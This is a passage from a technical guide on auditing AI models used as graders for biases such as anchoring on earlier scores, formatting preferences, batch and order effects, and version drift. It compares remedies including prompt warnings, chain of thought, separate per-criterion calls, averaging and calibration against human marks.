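A non-significant result doesn't show that a judge is unbiased, because a small or noisy test can miss a real bias. To claim that no material bias exists, the tester needs an equivalence test, which starts from a margin, the largest acceptable shift in score. The margin should depend on the consequences of a shift. If a tenth of all answers score less than 0.1 above the pass mark, a drop of 0.1 could fail that tenth, so 0.1 might be a sensible margin.

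The usual method is two one-sided tests, one to reject a shift below −0.1 and one to reject a shift above +0.1. Both tests reject when the 90% interval lies entirely between those limits. For the irrelevant number in the example, the estimated shift is −0.02, with a 90% interval from about −0.15 to 0.11. The test detected no effect of the irrelevant number, but the data don't establish that the effect is smaller than 0.1 in either direction.

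For a judge with no bias at all and a standard deviation of 0.6, an 80% chance of passing this test requires about

((1.645 + 1.28) × 0.6 / 0.1)² ≈ 310 answers.

Halving the margin would take four times as many answers. A judge can also pass even if its scores on individual answers change, because increases and decreases can cancel in the average. The tester should also check the flip rate and test any important group of answers separately.

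### Order of answers and criteria

If the judge grades several answers in one prompt, the tester can use subtraction to separate the effect of answer order from the effect of which answers share a batch, as Xie and Alanwar did. The judge grades the same batches twice, then grades them with the answers shuffled within each batch, and then grades the answers in new random batches.

To find the direction of the influence, the tester places each target answer directly after a strong answer in one prompt and after a weak one in another, keeping the rest of the batch the same. If the targets average 3.4 after strong answers and 3.6 after weak ones, there is a contrast effect of 0.2 points.

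When a rubric has several criteria, each should appear equally often in every position. With four criteria, the orders 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2 do this, and they also place each criterion directly after each of the others exactly once. A similar comparison can test the effect of the rubric's layout, such as the order of score descriptions, which Li and colleagues varied.

Planting a flaw in an answer can show whether one criterion's score affects another. Suppose a wrong date should lower an answer's accuracy score but not its clarity score, yet the clarity score falls by 0.6 when the judge scores accuracy first and by 0.4 when it scores clarity first. The difference of 0.2 is evidence that the low accuracy score lowered the clarity score. The other 0.4 can't come from the accuracy score, because clarity falls by that much even when the judge hasn't scored accuracy yet. It may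 come from an overall impression, or the wrong date may make the answer harder to follow.

### Repeating the audit

An audit applies only to the version of the judge that the tester used. Sunkavalli had old and new versions of several models grade the same 977 Portuguese essays. The table gives the change in mean score, on a 1000-point scale, and the 90% interval for the change in agreement with human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

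| Version change | Change in mean score | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts in the mean exceeded the threshold for chance. If a school had switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 mid-year, its students' average would have fallen by 133 points with no change in their writing.

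Sunkavalli had also set an equivalence margin of 0.02 for the change in agreement, and none of the five passed. The Llama interval includes zero but extends beyond 0.02, so agreement may or may not have changed. The Opus interval excludes zero and extends just past −0.02, so agreement probably declined, but only slightly.

Scoring a small, fixed set of answers with both versions can detect such changes. Using the same 20 essays would have detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. Tracking agreement with human marks is less efficient. With 20 essays, it would have detected the 133-point shift 77% of the time, and it doesn't show how far or in which direction the scores moved.

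To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift in scores, you need about (2.8 × standard deviation / shift)² answers. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.6, you need about 70 answers to detect a shift of 0.2 points.

These checks detect a change in the judge's general strictness. But a new version could give plain answers the same average score and still respond differently to an earlier score or to formatting, so the tester has to repeat the anchoring and style tests as well. The change in a bias is again a difference between two differences. With 60 answers, its interval is about ±0.21, which is too wide to detect a bias growing from −0.35 to −0.45.

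The old version of a judge may not be available for a later comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 became inaccessible on the platform during Sunkavalli's study. The loss was detected through a separate set of 12 essays, which each judge scored at temperature 0 at three points in the study. Such a set can also reveal an unannounced change to a model whose name stays the same. An operator who keeps every score from each audit can still compare a new version with one that is no longer available.

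Rewording the rubric is also a reason to repeat the audit. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubrics, the judges' order from most lenient to most severe stayed nearly the same for the Portuguese rubric (a rank correlation of .89) but changed more for the English one (.56).

The table lists common symptoms with the test for each.

| Symptom | Test | Result that identifies the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Resubmitted answers score lower than equally good first attempts | Five versions of the prompt | The mean with a low earlier score is below the mean with an irrelevant number |
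| New scores stay close to earlier ones | Low and high earlier scores on the same answers | The anchoring index is clearly above zero |
| All resubmissions lose about the same amount | Earlier scores on both sides of the pass mark | The index is near zero, but the means are below the baseline |
| Tidy answers with errors pass | Sound and flawed content, each plain and formatted | Formatting raises flawed answers, and the feedback mentions their errors less often |
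| An answer's grade depends on the batch | Same batch twice, then shuffled, then new batches | More decisions change than between identical runs |
| Scores on different criteria are nearly the same | A flaw in one criterion, with the criteria in different orders | Another criterion's score falls further when it comes after the flawed one |
| Grades change when nothing else has | Baseline prompt twice | The flip rate is high and the average shift is near zero |
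| Average grades jump suddenly | Fixed answer set with the old and new versions | The mean difference between versions is clearly not zero |

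## Experiments on remedies

A remedy works if it shrinks the shift between the two conditions of a bias test. A higher score in the biased condition proves little, because many changes to a prompt make a judge more generous to every answer. The useful measure is again a difference between two differences:

effect of the remedy = (cue − no cue, with the remedy) − (cue − no cue, without it)

Each term is a mean score, and the cue is anything that shouldn't affect the grade, such as an earlier score or bullet points. If the cue lowers scores, the effect of a helpful remedy is positive. Agreement with human marks also matters, but it can improve while the bias stays the same.

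### Telling the judge to ignore the cue

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt with GPT-4.1, using the summary about relativity. One was a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The other asked for chain of thought, in which the judge writes out its reasoning step by step before giving a score. For each version of the prompt, they made 100 calls without metadata and 100 with each of four earlier scores between 1.0 and 3.9.

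| Prompt | Mean without earlier score | Mean with earlier score | Shift | Change per point of earlier score | Tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 | 515 |
| With warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 | 546 |
| With chain of thought | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 | 606 |

The warning did not reduce the shift. It raised the mean with an earlier score from 3.817 to 4.043, above the pass mark of 4.0, but it raised the mean without an earlier score by slightly more, leaving a shift of −0.457. The intervals for the shifts with and without the warning overlap, so the warning didn't clearly increase the shift.

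The warning did stop the earlier score's value from mattering, but GPT-4.1 still deducted almost half a point when the prompt contained any metadata.

The warning worked better in the compliance data, where GPT-4.1 sorted messaging campaigns into three categories. The table shows the share of samples it labelled correctly.

| Prompt | Classifier wrong, no label shown | Classifier wrong, its label shown | Classifier right, no label shown | Classifier right, random wrong label shown |
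|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.62% | 11.26% | 76.26% | 68.49% |
| With warning | 29.73% | 22.52% | 74.43% | 74.43% |
| With chain of thought | 36.94% | 22.52% | 68.04% | 62.56% |

For the 219 samples that the older classifier had labelled correctly, the warning reduced the loss of accuracy from 7.76 points to a net zero, an improvement with an interval of 1.8 to 13.7 points. Seven samples still changed from the correct label to the wrong one in the prompt, so at least seven others must have changed from wrong to correct.

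For the 222 samples the classifier got wrong, the warning only reduced the loss from 10.4 points to 7.2. The classifier's real mistakes may have been harder to disregard because they were more plausible than random labels, but the experiment didn't test this.

A warning used only 6% more tokens in the scoring experiment, but it may also lead the judge to disregard earlier labels that are correct, as about half of this classifier's labels were.

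The evidence on warnings about style is weaker. Jadhav and colleagues found slang penalties of up to 1.90 points despite instructions not to penalise style, which they call a failure of prompt-based debiasing. The instructions did not eliminate the penalty, but they may have reduced it. Every prompt included them, so the study had no comparison. Grading the same 240 answers without the instructions would measure their effect.

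### Reasoning before scoring

Chain of thought made anchoring worse on the relativity summary. The shift grew from −0.429 to −0.633, and the intervals don't overlap. The new score also depended almost twice as strongly on the earlier one. A straight line with the slope in the table gives a new score of about 3.1 after an earlier score of 1.0, and about 4.5 after a 3.9. On that line, the earlier 1.0 would have lowered the summary's score by almost 1.4 points, while the 3.9 would not have lowered it at all.

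One possible reason is that the judge's reasoning mentions the earlier failure, which can then influence the score a second time. The experiment can't confirm this, and it covers only one answer and one judge.

In the compliance data, chain of thought made GPT-4.1 disagree with the classifier more often, whether the classifier was right or wrong. With no label in the prompt, the model corrected more of the classifier's mistakes but got fewer of the other samples right. It labelled 231 of the 441 samples correctly, compared with 215 under the original prompt. A wrong label still lowered its accuracy in both groups. For the samples the classifier had labelled correctly, the loss shrank from 7.76 points to 5.48, but this change is well within the margin of error.

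Soumik tested three strategies for reducing markdown bias in pairwise comparisons, using five models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. In the first, the judge used chain of thought. In the second, it scored each answer on five criteria before choosing one. The third combined the reasoning and the criteria in one prompt, which was run twice with the answers in opposite orders, and a tie was counted if the verdicts differed. The table shows how often each judge agreed with human verdicts on 400 pairs of chatbot answers.

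| Judge | Original prompt | Chain of thought | Rubric | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 60.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 64.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The combined strategy raised agreement most, by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rubric alone made no significant difference for any judge.

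Chain of thought lowered Claude's markdown bias score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. The combined strategy gave Claude its best agreement with people but left Claude's markdown bias at 0.73, slightly higher than with the original prompt. Choosing a strategy by human agreement would therefore have kept all of Claude's preference for markdown. Each bias score comes from about 100 verdicts and has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way, so even the reductions from chain of thought are uncertain.

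Chain of thought also increased some judges' preference for longer answers. When the extra length was only filler, GPT-4o's preference for the longer answer rose from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude's rose from −0.12 to +0.06.

On a harder set of 200 pairs, where the worse answer has some superficial appeal, chain of thought raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%. The combined strategy lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 83.5% to 76.5% and Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%. Soumik attributes these drops to ties, which occur when a model gives different verdicts for the two answer orders and which discard a correct verdict. This can't fully explain Llama's drop, because its accuracy also fell to 58.5% with the rubric alone.

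In the scoring experiment, chain of thought used 18% more tokens than the original prompt. The combined strategy doubles the number of calls. Neither method removes anything from the answer, but the tie rule can discard a correct verdict.

### Removing the cue before grading

Withholding the earlier score is the simplest remedy for anchoring, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend it where the workflow allows. It needs no separate experiment, because a prompt without the earlier score is the baseline from which the shift in scores is measured, so the shift is zero by definition.

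Removing earlier scores can also remove useful information. In the compliance data, GPT-4.1 got 215 of the 441 samples right without seeing any labels. When shown the classifier's 222 incorrect labels, it corrected only 25. The experiment never showed it the 219 correct labels. To match its original total, it would have needed to get 190 of those 219 samples right, or 87%, compared with 76% when it saw no labels. Seeing the correct labels might have raised its accuracy that far.

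An operator can keep the earlier score without showing it to the judge. The judge grades the answer blind, and a script then averages the two scores or sends disagreements to a person. In the compliance data, blind grading would have flagged 34% of the classifier's mistakes for review, compared with 18% when GPT-4.1 saw the label.

Some judges have to check whether a revision fixed the faults in an earlier draft, so they need a description of those faults. The prompt could list the faults and leave out the score, although the list would also reveal that the draft failed.

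For style, the equivalent remedy is to remove formatting before grading. Soumik recommends this for comparisons between models but didn't test it. If two versions differ only in their markdown symbols, deleting the symbols makes them identical and removes the bias. Real answers are harder to equalise, because a bulleted list without its bullets becomes a string of fragments, which a judge might score below an answer written as prose. Removing formatting could therefore reverse the bias, so that answers written with markdown are penalised.

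A test would score three versions of each answer: the original markdown, the same text with the symbols removed, and ordinary prose with the same content. The remedy works if the last two get the same score.

A script that strips formatting takes almost no compute, but it can delete information that the judge needs. Asterisks mark bold type in markdown and multiplication in a program, so a careless script can break correct code. Tables lose their columns, and if the rubric rewards a clear layout, the judge can no longer grade it. One solution is to grade accuracy on the plain text and layout on the original, in separate calls.

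### One call for each criterion

Separate calls also prevent the score for one criterion from influencing the next. In an exploratory test added after the registered study, Sunkavalli had six inexpensive judges grade 125 of the Portuguese essays with one call for each of the five competencies. The median residual halo fell from .31 to .16.

Part of the reduction in halo may come from random variation. When a judge scores all five competencies in one reply, a run that happens to be lenient can raise all five scores together, which counts as halo. Separate calls vary independently, so the correlation between scores would fall even if the judge's overall impression of the essay still affected every score. Lower halo also doesn't guarantee more accurate scores.

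The best evidence on accuracy comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch ran three current low-cost models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on about 1,000 items with human labels, including essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. Items averaged about five criteria each. The models assessed an item's criteria one at a time in one run and all together in another.

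Across all the data, judging the whole rubric at once was more accurate by 1.5 percentage points for Luna, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek. The differences for Luna and Gemini were statistically clear, but they depended on one set of learner essays, where both models did about six points better with the whole rubric. All three judges scored those essays too low whether or not they judged the whole rubric at once. Gemini's average was 0.67 levels below the human average with the whole rubric, compared with 0.77 without it. When that set was excluded, the differences were −0.5 points for Luna, −0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek, all within the margin of error.

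Individual verdicts changed much more than accuracy did. Switching modes changed 24% of Luna's verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. Rerunning identical whole-rubric requests on a tenth of the items changed 14%, 7% and 12% of the verdicts, so about half of the changes could be ordinary noise. The two modes also ran eight days apart, and the providers may have updated the models in between.

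Judging criteria separately took five times as many calls as judging them together, but cost about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's bill also depended on how an intermediary routed the requests.

A RAND report, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion with older models. It compared five grading methods using GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, their mini versions and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models graded student essays, answers about biology techniques, records of an AI agent ordering DNA, and replies to harmful requests. A single call with the whole rubric was the most reliable method overall.

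The method closest to separate calls judged each required item of an answer in its own call and added up the yes-or-no results. It had no consistent advantage, though Dev and colleagues think it may help with small models or long lists of requirements. In the biology test the lists had up to 22 items, so one answer could need 22 calls. Another method broke the rubric into weighted subcriteria and consistently did worse than the single call. That method also rewrote the rubric, so its poor result isn't evidence against separate calls.

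The report's headline figure, a 9 to 25 point reduction in error, comes from comparing the tested models with weaker judges that used the same kind of single-rubric prompt, so it doesn't measure the benefit of using a single call.

These results are consistent with the drop in halo, because the RAND and September 2026 comparisons measured accuracy on each criterion or answer, not whether errors on different criteria were correlated. Separate calls are most useful when students see a profile of their strengths and weaknesses, but they may remove useful context. A judge given only the "clarity" criterion might deduct marks for a factual error that another criterion already covers, so the student would lose marks for it twice.

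### Averaging repeated calls

Averaging several calls gives a more stable score, but it doesn't remove a bias that is present in every call. The mean squared error of an average of k calls shows why:

mean squared error = b² + v + σ² / k

Here b is the judge's constant offset from the human marks, v is its lasting disagreement with them about particular essays, and σ² is the variance between repeated calls. More calls reduce only the last term.

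Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 189 points below the human marks on average. With three calls per essay, its typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was 243 points on the 1000-point scale. The variance between repeated calls averaged 1,877 across Sunkavalli's twelve judges. If Claude's variance was similar, its typical error would be about 246 points with one call and 242 with unlimited calls. Removing the 189-point offset would lower the three-call error to about 153 points.

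Using several models as judges only helps if they make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that all three of their judges gave lower scores than the human raters on average in six of the seven datasets with graded scales. The median of the three judges' scores was not clearly more accurate than the best single judge on any of the nine datasets. This comparison is slightly unfair to the median, because the researchers picked the best judge after seeing the results.

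Averaging helps when random variation is the main problem, as when a judge picks the best of several close answers. It also helps somewhat with batch effects, although voting over different orders left more than half of the flips in place. The compute needed rises almost in proportion to the number of calls. Averaging can also hide a wide spread between calls, which may be a sign that an answer needs a human marker.

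### Calibration against human marks

Calibration corrects a judge's scores using answers that people have already marked. Sunkavalli tested three methods. A mean offset adds the same number of points to every score so that the judge's average matches the human average. Linear equating also matches the spread of the scores. Equipercentile equating replaces each score with the human mark at the same percentile.

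A mean offset calculated from 10 human-marked essays reduced the judges' average error from 191 points to 167. With 30 essays the error fell to 162, and with 100 it fell to 160. The table shows the results with 100 essays. Its last two columns give shares of all essays for Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the inexpensive judges, with a pass mark of 600.

| Calibration | Typical error, average of 12 judges | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
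|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Calibration removed most of the false failures but added false passes, and 26% of essays still got the wrong result. Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should make pass/fail decisions alone. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from errors in the human marks. Equipercentile equating did worst because it estimates a whole curve from 100 essays and overfits them.

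A constant correction works poorly for a bias that varies between answers. Adding back the average loss of 0.43 on the relativity summary would give it a score of about 3.85 when the earlier score was 1.0 and 4.63 when it was 3.9, so the same summary would still fail in one case and pass in the other. With the warning in the prompt, the loss was nearly the same whatever the earlier score, so a constant correction would have removed it, but this result holds for only one answer.

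Calibration for style has the same limitation. If a judge deducts two points for slang and few of the calibration essays contain any, the correction will barely change that penalty. If the human markers also dislike slang, the correction will reproduce their preference.

The main drawback of calibration is that it requires 30 to 100 human marks for each rubric and each version of the judge. A correction from one rubric may not suit another. When the judges gave the same Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity changed by between −0.79 (about 140 points) and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Switching to separate calls or adding a warning can also change a judge's severity, so calibration should come after every other change to the prompt.
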